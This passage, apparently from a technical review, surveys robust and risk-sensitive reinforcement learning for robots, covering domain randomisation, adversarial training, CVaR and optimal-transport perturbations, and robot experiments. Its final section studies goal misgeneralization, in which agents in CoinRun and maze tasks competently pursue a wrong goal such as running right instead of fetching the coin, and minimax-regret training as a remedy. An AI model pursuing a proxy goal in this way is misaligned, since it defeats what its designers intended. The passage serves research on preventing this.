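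The table also lacks a row for domain randomisation combined with a risk measure. The randomised policies only had to keep their average cost over the training environments within the limit. A walker with a cost of 40 when its torso is short and 160 when it is long averages exactly 100, so it passes in training but fails with every long torso. CVaR over the worst half of environments would be 160, which would rule out that policy. EPOpt had already combined randomised simulators with CVaR, and the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes it alongside plain randomisation and adversarial training. However, EPOpt's tasks had no safety limit. The four-point gap between 76% and 80% therefore comes from comparing a cautious method trained in one environment with a risk-neutral method trained in many.

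### Randomising the wrong parameter

Domain randomisation that varied the right parameter earned the highest reward of any method. It drew training values uniformly from the middle half of the test range, for example torso lengths between 0.2 and 0.4. In the two running tasks, it did not reliably stay within the safety limit at values outside the training range.

When training randomised a different parameter from the one the tests changed, nearly all the benefit of randomisation disappeared. Training varied pole mass or ground friction, while the tests still changed pole length, torso length or torso density. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the cart-pole task these policies broke the safety limit in more tests than policies trained without randomisation.

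Randomising the right parameter instead of the wrong one made a difference of 21 points, far more than the difference between randomising the right parameter and using risk-averse model uncertainty. EPOpt's hopper coped with changes in torso mass, which its training had not varied, but that training did vary related properties, whereas ground friction has little to do with torso length. Someone who knows what will change, and has a simulator that can change it, gains reward and loses little safety by randomising. The case for altered transitions is strongest when nobody knows what will change.

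### Disturbances chosen to do harm

In adversarial training, a second network learns to raise the cost and takes over the robot's actions at random moments. The 82% in the table comes from an adversary that acted on 5% of steps. Queeney and colleagues repeated the experiment with the usual setting of 10% and got 88%, the highest figure among the methods trained with the same safe-training algorithm. However, the resulting policies earned on average only 0.95 times the reward of the baseline policies, which had no protection.

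In the quadruped tasks, adversarial training produced policies with almost no cost in the tests, but it had the highest cost during training because the adversary acts in the training environment. That is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real robot.

Queeney and colleagues' own method moves the adversary out of the environment. It stretches and shrinks recorded movements as before, but a small network chooses how, looking for the changes that raise the estimated cost most, and another does the same for lower reward. The method limits the changes by their optimal transport cost, which is the least effort needed to turn one distribution of next states into another by moving probability from place to place. Queeney and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, planning for the worst distribution within a budget ε is the same as moving each recorded next state by the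 most harmful rule g:

$$\max_g\ \mathbb E\big[V_c(g(s'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\big[d(s',g(s'))\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

V_c is the estimated future cost, and d is the effort of a move, measured here as the squared proportional change averaged over the coordinates. In theory, each state and action has its own budget, but the implementation uses one budget averaged over the training data. This lets the network make its largest changes when they do the most harm.

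Optimal transport goes beyond the reweighting that underlies CVaR and the entropic measure because it can change the next state itself. The physics in these tasks is deterministic, so there is only one possible next state at each step, and reweighting has no effect.

The resulting policies met the safety limit in 87% of tests, with a reward of 1.06 and a cost of 0.34. In Queeney and colleagues' significance tests, they were safer than policies trained with risk-averse model uncertainty, domain randomisation or the 5% adversary, but did not differ significantly in safety from those trained with the 10% adversary. The changes used to train them averaged only about 2%, against 10% for the random changes.

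The number of coordinates may explain how such small changes could have a larger effect. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022), which used the same suite, lists 5 coordinates for the cart-pole, 24 for the walker and 78 for the quadruped. Random changes to 78 coordinates mostly offset one another, while chosen changes all shift the estimated cost in the same direction. If that cost is roughly linear in the changes, the shift is proportional to 0.02√n for 2% chosen changes to n coordinates, and to about 0.087 for random changes under the Wang transform, whatever n is. The chosen changes are then stronger once n exceeds about 19, which holds for the walker and the quadruped but not for the cart-pole.

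The underlying safe-training algorithm also mattered. When Queeney and colleagues replaced it with one that gradually adjusts a penalty on cost, ordinary safe training rose from 51% to 62% and the optimal-transport version from 87% to 92%. The 11-point gain for ordinary training, which has no protection against altered robots, was nearly twice what the risk measure added. But the ordinary policies also broke the safety limit 15% of the time during training, up from 3%.

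Each method protects against a particular kind of disturbance:

| Method | What it assumes may go wrong | What training needs |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | A named parameter takes another value within a set range | A simulator with adjustable parameters |
| Adversarial training | Some actions are replaced by harmful ones | An adversary that can act in the environment |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | Each movement is up to 20% too large or too small, at random | One environment |
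| Optimal-transport perturbations | Movements are off by about 2% on average, in the most harmful way | One environment |

The methods in the last two rows need no knowledge of particular parameters, but they assume that a change in the environment only scales movement. Both multiply the recorded movement, so a coordinate that did not move stays where it was. Neither can therefore represent a steady wind that would slowly tip over a motionless robot.

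### Risk at every step or over the whole episode

The risk measures in the hopper experiment ranked the returns of whole episodes. Risk-averse model uncertainty applies its measure again at every step, to a future that it has already valued pessimistically. For rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) writes such a stepwise measure as

$$\rho\big[R_0+\gamma\,\rho[R_1+\gamma\,\rho[R_2+\cdots]]\big].$$

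The two approaches can give very different values. Suppose an agent receives two independent rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, with no discounting. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The worst half of these outcomes consists of the 0 and half of the 1s, so CVaR at 50%, which is their average, is 0.5. Applying CVaR step by step instead gives the second reward a value of 0, the average of its worst half. The total is then the first reward plus 0, and its worst half also averages 0.

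The difference grows with episode length. With 100 draws, the total averages 50 and its worst half averages about 46. The stepwise value is still 0, as if all 100 draws came out badly. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) gives an example where stepwise CVaR at 10% accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5. A designer who asks for "the worst half" at every step therefore gets far more caution than the phrase suggests, and how much more depends on the number of steps. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) also describes stepwise measures as typically hard to interpret.

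Stepwise measures remain popular because they are consistent over time. Suppose the agent can swap its second draw for a certain 0.4. If it judges its options at the start by the worst half of the totals, keeping the draw is worth 0.5 and swapping it is worth 0.4, so it plans to keep the draw. If the first draw is then 0 and the agent applies the same measure to what is left, the second draw is worth 0, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the certain 0.4. A stepwise agent plans to swap from the start and does so.

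Consistency also makes dynamic programming possible. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that the best policy under a stepwise measure depends only on the current state, unlike the best policy for whole-episode CVaR. The stepwise measure is therefore easy to use in a critic trained on single transitions, even for someone who mainly cares about the episode total.

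### A parameter that stays the same

Risk-averse model uncertainty draws new alterations for every transition, as if the robot's body changed at every step. Domain randomisation usually draws a torso length once and keeps it for the episode, which is closer to the tests. Caution at each step may or may not suit a fixed parameter, depending on whether the same value is harmful throughout.

| How the payments arise | Possible totals | Worst half of the total | Worst half at each step |
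|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate draws | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One draw that sets both payments alike | 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One draw that sets them oppositely | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column treats each reward as a new draw, as the method does. In the middle case, the stepwise value is exactly right because a heavy body is bad at both steps, so assuming a bad draw each time matches the lasting disadvantage. In the bottom case, a heavy body hurts at one step and helps at the other, so the total is always 1. The stepwise measure is instead calculated as if the body were heavy when weight hurts and light when weight would help.

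A plain average over alterations redrawn at each step errs in the other direction. Movements that are too long at one step and too short at the next largely cancel over an episode, while a torso that is too long affects every step. Correcting this error may account for part of the risk measure's extra six points.

Worst-case training raises the same issue in a stronger form. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the example of a shop ordering stock. If an adversary can choose customer demand separately for every state and action, it picks low demand whenever the shop orders a lot and high demand whenever it orders little, even though real customers don't know the size of the order. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that an adversary that can choose again at each step, after seeing the state and action, can make these separate choices even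 if the original set of environments tied them together.

Restricting the adversary can produce better policies. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) limits how much the environment may change from one step to the next. In its experiments, policies trained this way outperformed those from M2TD3 and RARL, two adversarial methods also used in the benchmark studies, even when tested without that limit.

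Zhang and colleagues' method also trains in one environment, and it subtracts a penalty from the value of actions whose outcome is sensitive to small changes in the next state. They tested it separately with parameters fixed for each episode and with parameters that drifted at random during the episode. In the quadruped walking task, it had the best average rank of six methods when parameters were fixed. When each parameter drifted, a standard penalty on large network weights did best, and Zhang and colleagues' method came first or second for three of the four parameters. They suggest that drifting parameters reach extreme values less often, so the policy needs less caution.

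### Caution added to randomised simulators

An example from As and colleagues shows how a policy trained with domain randomisation can be unsafe even when every simulator is nearly right. An agent chooses once between two actions, either of which may lead to a state that brings both reward and cost. In every simulator, action A leads there with probability 55% and action B with probability 50%. The cost limit allows a probability of up to 55%. In reality, both probabilities are five points higher. The trained policy chooses A because it earns more and just meets the limit in simulation, but in the real system A reaches the state with probability 60% and exceeds the limit. No choice of training distribution helps, because all the simulators share the error.

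SPiDR, a method from As and colleagues, combines varied training with caution by penalising disagreement between randomised simulators, though this penalty is not the risk measure over environments that was missing from the table. They tested it on a remote-controlled car, with five trials per policy, and on a four-legged robot, with ten. Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but broke them by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within them. SPiDR also did better at the car task, because the policies trained with plain randomisation often drove past their target. Eight simulators were enough to estimate disagreement in simulated tests, and even 32 added little to the training time.

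As and colleagues also tested risk-averse model uncertainty on the four-legged robot. The robot followed its commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas with SPiDR it completed all of them. The comparison is harsh on risk-averse model uncertainty, which they left at its default settings and which had performed about as well as SPiDR on tasks from the simulated suite. Alterations of up to 20% that suit a simulated walker may be the wrong size or kind for a real robot.

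Zhang and colleagues compared their single-environment method with domain randomisation on another four-legged robot, in 50 trials per policy. Their method could replace domain randomisation for standing up, but randomising mass, motor strength, sensor delay and similar properties worked better for walking. They suggest combining the two methods.

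## Three robot studies of how much caution helps

Most of the safety experiments compared a cautious method at one setting with an incautious one. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) varied the degree of caution. They trained policies to make a four-legged robot walk at commanded speeds, using either the ordinary objective or CVaR at a level of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. All six kinds of policy were trained on flat ground in the same simulator, which randomised the stiffness and damping of the joints and added sensor noise, so differences between them come from the objective.

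### A floor under the worst episodes

Zeng and Dixit keep the average return as the objective and add a floor b for the worst episodes:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)\ge b .$$

A multiplier λ turns the floor into a penalty, which grows for as long as CVaR is below b. Write η for an estimate of the return at the edge of the worst fraction α. An episode with return R then counts in the update as

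$$R-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(\eta-R,\,0).$$

With α = 25%, λ = 0.5 and η = 300, for example, an episode that returns 100 counts as 100 − 2 × 200 = −300, while one that returns 600 still counts as 600. The policy therefore still learns from good episodes, which standard CVaR training discards. In tests at the 25% level, the method learned more slowly than PPO at first but ended with about the same return in the training environment.

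After each round, the floor b is reset to 30% of the current cutoff return for the worst fraction of episodes plus 70% of its old value. The cutoff is never lower than the average of the returns below it, so once training levels off, b stays above CVaR and λ rises to its preset maximum. In effect, the method then maximises the average return minus a fixed penalty for bad episodes. Earlier work had proved safety guarantees for policies that satisfy such a floor, but those guarantees don't apply when the policy stays below it.

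### Eight changed simulators and three real surfaces

Zeng and Dixit trained ten policies at each level and tested them in eight changed simulators:

| Change in the simulator | Objective that did best |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the measured speed | CVaR, 5% |
| Commands delayed by 0.05 seconds | CVaR, 5% |
| Rough ground, up to 10 cm | Low CVaR levels |
| Random pushes every 5 seconds | Low CVaR levels |
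| Friction between 0.3 and 0.7 | CVaR, 25% |
| Sensor readings often out of date | CVaR, 25% |
| Joint stiffness between 10 and 50 | Ordinary |
| Slope of 20 degrees | Ordinary |

According to the paper's abstract, the risk-aware policy nearly doubled average and worst-case performance in unseen environments. That holds for the speed error and the delay, but not for the other six changes. Zeng and Dixit suggest that ordinary training did better on stiffness and slope because those tests were closest to the training conditions. This explanation is hard to accept, since training included no slopes and its stiffness range, 22 to 27, was an eighth as wide as the test range.

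They then ran three of the policies on a real robot, a Unitree Go2. The grass was artificial turf with soft cones 11 cm high hidden underneath. Times on grass are how long the robot stayed on its feet, up to 80 seconds, while times on the other surfaces are how long it took to finish.

| Surface | Objective | Success | Time | Reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | Ordinary | 100% | 12.0 s | 1.35 |
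| Flat floor | CVaR, 25% | 100% | 15.0 s | 1.31 |
| Flat floor | CVaR, 5% | 100% | 18.0 s | 1.05 |
| Ramp | Ordinary | 30% | 7.4 s | 1.18 |
| Ramp | CVaR, 25% | 70% | 12.5 s | 1.32 |
| Ramp | CVaR, 5% | 55% | 19.0 s | 0.95 |
| Grass | Ordinary | 55% | 64.2 s | 1.09 |
| Grass | CVaR, 25% | 60% | 59.2 s | 1.14 |
| Grass | CVaR, 5% | 85% | 77.0 s | 1.01 |

On the flat floor, where nothing went wrong, the most cautious policy took 50% longer than the ordinary one and gained nothing. On the ramp, the middle level of caution did best. The ordinary policy often lost its balance there, and the most cautious one took short steps and failed to climb in 30% of trials. On the grass, the most cautious policy stayed upright most often but tended to stop. When the team commanded a speed of 1 metre per second and a cone trapped one of the robot's feet, the robot no longer moved forward.

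The paper reports 15 trials for each combination, but 15 trials can't produce success rates of 30% or 70%. All the reported rates would be possible with 20 trials. Whether there were 15 or 20, the gap between 30% and 70% on the ramp is barely large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap between 55% and 60% on the grass could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing the level during use

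No level was best on every surface, and nobody may know the surface in advance. Zeng and Dixit therefore let the robot choose among the three policies with a bandit, a rule that repeatedly picks from several options and learns which one pays best. After each short episode, it computes a score for every policy k:

$$\hat\mu_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat v_k\ln(3/\delta)}{N_k}}+\frac{3B\ln(3/\delta)}{N_k}.$$

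Here μ̂ₖ and v̂ₖ are the average and variance of the policy's returns so far, Nₖ is the number of times it has run, B is the range of possible returns, and δ is a small number that shrinks over time. The robot next runs the policy with the highest score. The last two terms are large for a policy that has run only a few times, so the robot retries policies whose early returns were low by chance.

In seven trials per surface, the bandit settled within about two minutes on the ordinary policy for the flat floor and the 25% policy for the ramp, each of which had the highest reward on its surface. On the grass, it eliminated the 5% policy, which had the highest success rate, and divided its choices almost evenly between the other two. The bandit ranks policies by average reward, the risk-neutral criterion that training had modified. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this overlooks the risk of failure.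 Ranking by the worst episodes might keep the safer policy, but the robot would have to fall often enough to measure how bad those episodes are for each policy.

Two papers from 2021 had already looked for ways to change the risk level without retraining. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) gave the policy its CVaR level as an input. They drew a new level for each training episode, so one network learned to act at all of them. In simulated tests of a wheeled robot with a narrow field of view, collisions per episode fell from 1.15 at the risk-neutral setting to 0.59 at 50%. At 25%, collisions rose to 0.67 and the reward dropped from 451 to 404. Ordinary SAC had 1.76 collisions per episode, so the risk-neutral setting already achieved about half of the improvement from SAC to the 50% setting. That half probably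 came from the critic, which learned the whole distribution of returns instead of the average.

The robot then drove a 54-metre course through a real office, once in each direction with each policy. Ordinary SAC hit something five times. The adjustable policy set to 25% had no collisions and took about as long, at 107 and 114 seconds against 115 and 111 for SAC. A policy trained only for the 25% level also had no collisions but took 141 and 128 seconds. Two runs per policy are too few to say why caution slowed one of these policies and not the other.

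In Choi and colleagues' system, a person still has to set the level. Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tie it to how unfamiliar the current state is. A network with fixed random weights converts each state into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict those numbers from the states met in training. The prediction error u, divided by its running average, is large for unfamiliar states. The CVaR level is then

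$$\alpha=e^{-u},$$

which gives 37% for a state of average unfamiliarity and 5% when the error is three times the average.

Schubert and colleagues set out to show that a fixed level is inadequate. They trained an agent to cross a grid with lava in a light south wind, then tested about ten CVaR levels in other winds. The best level was 10% in a north wind and 90% in an east wind. But each level had only 100 test episodes. If all ten levels had the same true failure rate of 27% in the north wind, chance alone would typically produce measured rates from about 20% to 34%. The actual rates ranged from 22% to 33%. The differences in the other winds are also consistent with chance, so this experiment provides no evidence that the level mattered.

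Their experiments on simulated robots are stronger. With friction and mass varied by up to 20%, a four-legged "ant" did better with a fixed level of 25% than with 75%, while a hopper did better with 75%. The adaptive rule beat every fixed level on the ant by at least 14% and roughly matched the best one on the hopper. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it had a quarter as many failures as the risk-neutral agent, although fixed levels of 50% and 75% earned more reward. However, a robot that is careful in unfamiliar situations may not explore. When the ant's physics didn't change, the robot stayed cautious in some training runs and learned much less than in others.

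*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the useful amount of caution can be very small. In its tests, a simulated boat had to navigate obstacles and hidden currents. In the easiest setting, a network trained for average return reached its goal in 92.7% of trials. When the same network chose its actions by the worst quarter of predicted returns, success fell to 30.7%, and successful trips took 83 seconds instead of 35. Only about 1% of the trials ran out of time. In the other failures, the boat hit an obstacle or left the permitted area, so too much caution made it less safe as well as slower. A rule that increased caution near obstacles had the same 92.7% success rate as using no caution.

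The method that did best there reweights the predicted returns towards the bad ones, within a relative-entropy limit of 0.005. For normally distributed returns, this lowers an action's value by about √(2 × 0.005) = 0.1 standard deviations. CVaR at 25% lowers it by 1.27 standard deviations, more than twelve times as much. In the hardest setting, the method raised the success rate to 86.7%, from 82.7% for the same network without caution, but this gain is uncertain because results varied by a similar amount between the three sets of test layouts.

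### Crossing a crowd behind a safety layer

Caution can also come from a separate check on every action. In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot crosses a 12-metre square full of moving obstacles. The policy outputs a velocity, and a safety layer replaces it with the nearest velocity that meets a safety condition.

The condition uses the quantity h, the squared distance to an obstacle minus the squared distance at which the two would touch. It requires

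$$H=\dot h+c\,h\ge 0,$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and c is a positive constant. The robot may approach quickly from far away but has to slow down as h nears zero. The obstacles are unpredictable, though. Each one tends to continue forward with probability 60% and swerves left or right with probability 20% each, and random noise affects its speed in all three cases. H is therefore uncertain. For each case, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the layer requires the CVaR of H to be at least zero:

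$$\mu-\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma\ge 0,$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. At α = 50%, the mean has to be at least 0.80σ, and at 5% at least 2.06σ. The policy chooses α, up to 50%, and can also add a margin to the obstacle's radius. Training adjusts the policy through the layer, so it learns from the reward when to be careful.

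The policy trained among 20 obstacles. In tests with 30, it reached its goal in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 42.4% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its successful trips took 16.25 seconds on average, and the ordinary policy's took 5.85. The episodes the ordinary policy completed were probably easier, so the difference in time on the same episodes may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method in tests with 20 obstacles:

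| Policy | Success | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 80.4% | 6.4 s |
| Layer with fixed risk level and margin | 84.8% | 12.8 s |
| Layer with learned risk level | 85.4% | 13.0 s |
| Layer with learned margin | 92.0% | 13.0 s |
| Layer with both learned | 97.0% | 14.4 s |

The fixed layer accounts for most of the lost time but only a small part of the gain in success. Learning the risk level by itself added 0.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance over 500 test episodes. Learning the margin added 7.2 points, and learning the risk level as well added another 5.0, so the two seem to work better together. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger margin gives the robot space and time to react to changing danger.

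None of these rows keeps the layer and drops only CVaR. The nearest comparison is with BarrierNet, an earlier method that also trains a policy through a safety layer but treats the obstacles' motion as certain. With 20 obstacles, BarrierNet succeeded in 64.4% of episodes and DiffCVaR in 66.2% for a robot that has to turn to change direction. For a robot that can move in any direction, the figures were 68.2% and 72.4%. These gains of two to four points also include the effect of the learned margin. In controllers without learning, adding CVaR at a fixed level made little difference for one robot and slightly lowered success for the other. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the layer and the margin rather than from CVaR.

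The same method scored 66% in one comparison with 20 obstacles and 97% in the other, so the two setups must differ. In the main experiments, the policy receives data only about the nearest obstacle. In the ablation, the policy without a safety layer uses a graph-based observation, which can represent several obstacles. It scored 80%, while the ordinary policy in the main comparison scored 56%. If the ordinary policy in the 30-obstacle test lacked the graph-based observation, part of the 46-point gap comes from the difference in observations.

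Caution did not improve performance on the training reward either. The average discounted return was 3.31 without the layer and 3.21 with the full method, because discounting reduces the value of arriving late. An operator who wants collisions penalised more heavily than they are in this reward would still prefer the full method.

The paper proves a safety guarantee much weaker than the measured results. If the layer allows a total risk of α at each step, the chance of finishing K steps without a collision is at least (1 − α)^K. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so at α = 50% the guaranteed chance falls to 0.1% after one second. Guaranteeing a 95% chance over a 14.4-second trip would require α below 0.04%. The guarantee also depends on having the true probabilities of each obstacle's movements, which the simulator supplied.

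### Plans ranked by their best result

The walking robot and the boat both lost progress when they were too cautious. In a task where progress depends on touching something, the worst-case rule can prevent it almost entirely. Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, studied Push-T, a simulated task in which a small ball pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. They trained no policy. A planner chooses each action by simulating possible futures:

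1. Generate 128 plans for the next half second by adding random changes to the previous plan.
2. Simulate each plan in several copies of the task with different friction, contact stiffness, masses and motor strength.
3. Combine each plan's costs across the copies into one number.
4. Carry out the first action of the plan with the lowest number, then start again.

In step 3, the planner used the average cost, the highest cost (risk-averse) or the lowest cost (risk-seeking). The task itself ran with one fixed set of physical properties, which was drawn from the same ranges as the copies' properties and was unknown to the planner.

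Ranking by the lowest cost gave the best or nearly the best results, and performed most strongly with around 16 copies. Ranking by the average cost came in between. Ranking by the highest cost was generally worst and got worse with more copies, and the ball often stalled without moving the block towards the target.

Esteban and colleagues explain this with two plans and three copies of the task:

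| Plan | Costs in the three copies | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 8, 9 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Plan A makes a useful push in one copy and goes badly in the other two, while plan B is mediocre in all three. Ranking the plans by highest or average cost selects B, and ranking them by lowest cost selects A. If B leaves the block where it is, the planner faces much the same choice a moment later and picks B again. If the planner tries A and the push works, the next plan starts closer to the goal. If the push fails, the planner can correct it almost at once. A milder preference for risk would also be enough to select A. With returns defined as minus the cost, the entropic measure favours A once β exceeds about 0.3.

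The example also suggests why extra copies hurt the worst-case rule. Suppose a push works in 90% of possible versions of the task. With four copies, it has a 34% chance of failing in at least one and getting a bad score. With 64 copies, that chance is 99.9%. The best-case rule has the opposite weakness. A push that works in only 5% of versions has a 56% chance of succeeding in at least one of 16 copies, and a 96% chance with 64. With many copies, the planner therefore gives good scores to pushes that almost always fail.

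Esteban and colleagues offer a more general explanation as a hypothesis. Good pushes occupy a narrow range of possible actions, and the planner finds them only if a random plan falls inside it. Suppose that this range is 0.3 units wide and that changes in physics shift it by up to 0.1 in either direction. The worst-case rule gives a low cost only to actions that work under every shift, a range 0.1 wide. The best-case rule gives a low cost to any action that works under some shift, a range 0.5 wide. Evenly spread random plans land in the second range five times as often. Many of these pushes will miss, but they bring the ball to places from which the next plan can do better.

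The evidence so far comes from one simulated task, with 20 trials of seven seconds for each combination of rule and number of copies. Esteban and colleagues call it extremely preliminary and leave open whether policy learning shows the same effect. A planner that simulates 128 alternatives before every action needs help finding a useful push, whereas a trained policy has already been through that search during training. Mistakes also matter little in this task, since a missed push loses only a fraction of a second. The Go2 could not recover from a fall on the ramp, where the ordinary policy was already too risky.

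## Coins and mazes in which training variations are too rare

When a robot loses its balance on a ramp, its policy lacks a skill that the new surface requires. A policy can also keep all its skills after the environment changes but use them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure, called goal misgeneralization, can happen when two goals call for the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of it in deep reinforcement learning.

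### A coin that was always at the end

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned exactly the same reward, so training did not favour learning one over the other. The training levels varied greatly in layout, which taught the agents to deal with new obstacles, but the coin's position never varied.

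Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and ran to the end, and moving it in more levels reduced this further. An agent running right will touch some coins by accident, so for comparison the team also worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin reached the visible coin somewhat more often than this, so they had not ignored it completely.

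A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) instead varied how far the coin could be from its usual position. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. More variation was needed in a maze where a mouse learned to reach cheese in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could be, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

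It can be hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In CoinRun, the policy and its critic learned different wrong goals in the same training run. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

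### What an average overlooks

A policy's regret in an environment is how far its return falls short of the best achievable return there. The sim-to-real gap in the earlier guarantees is the policy's regret in the real environment. The goal of minimax regret training is to minimise the policy's largest regret across all the environments.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in 1%. We can tell whether the mouse has learned to go to the cheese or to the corner only in the levels where the cheese is elsewhere.

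| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese but fails 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

A policy that goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01, lower than that of a slightly clumsy policy with the right goal. Its largest regret, however, is far higher than that of either the clumsy policy or the optimal one.

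Minimax regret also helps in the earlier example of 405 environments. The policy with the best average never tries the second action, so it has a regret of 50 in the one environment where that action is best. Trying the action once loses at most 0.5 in any environment, so a policy that does this is better under minimax regret, although it is worse under both the average and CVaR.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about each objective. Both theorems allow for imperfect training, which stops at a policy that scores within ε of the objective's best value.

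The first theorem concerns average return. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let a and b be the shares of revealing levels in training and in use. Suppose that in every revealing level, a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly can lose more than C. If a is no larger than ε, training could stop at such a policy, one that falls more than bC short of the best average return in use. For example, with a = 1%, ε = 2%, b = 100% and C = 0.9, a policy could look almost perfect in training and then lose over nine tenths of the possible return. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier to learn.

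The second theorem is that if a policy's largest regret across the levels is within ε of the minimum possible, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in each one, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any average over levels.

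This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The policy can see which level it is in.
- Training can use the revealing levels, although nobody needs to know in advance which ones they are or what the wrong goal might be.
- The reward is correct in those levels.
- Some procedure finds the levels with the largest regret. If it only comes close, the guarantee weakens by the amount it misses.

The first assumption fails for a robot that can't observe friction or mass. On the unknown floor where a wrong first action ends the episode, always playing the safe action C has a regret of 40 under either friction level, and no other policy has a lower maximum regret. If the robot then works only on high-friction floors, it earns 60 where action A would earn 100. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version of the theorem for hidden levels, and it allows exactly this shortfall of 40.

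### Cheese, dishes and keys

To test the theorems, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid in which each square had a 25% chance of containing a wall.

| Task | Reward | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | Go to the dish |
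| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys |

They varied the share of revealing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0 and 100% for comparison, and tested every policy on revealing levels. The baseline was domain randomisation, with new levels for every update. The regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels and alternate between two kinds of round:

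1. Draw new levels from the training distribution, run the policy in them without training, and keep those with the highest estimated regret.
2. Train on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.

One method, robust prioritised level replay, does only this. Another, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the levels it has just trained on and stores any altered level with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

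Plain randomisation needed about 10% revealing levels to learn the right goal in the corner task and in keys and chests, and about 1% in the dish task. Below that, its policies still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal on revealing ones. One reason may be that, at a share of 0.1%, fewer than a quarter of 256-level batches contain a revealing level, and plain randomisation discards the level after one update. The regret-based methods can keep it and train on it again.

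In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at a 1% share, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every share above zero when it used exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each level. This is a large improvement over randomisation, but such a program rarely exists outside simple mazes.

The practical version estimates regret as the highest return any policy has achieved in the level during training, minus the current policy's average return there. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than plain randomisation. Policies rarely get a high return by chance in a level with only three chests, so the highest recorded return is too low. This makes the estimated regret too low, and ACCEL passes over the levels the policy needs to train on.

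Every regret-based method in the main experiments also failed when revealing levels were rare enough, and none can store a level that never appears. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's changes move the cheese freely, ACCEL learned the right goal even with no revealing levels in the original distribution. But those changes widen the training distribution, so someone still has to think of varying the cheese's position.

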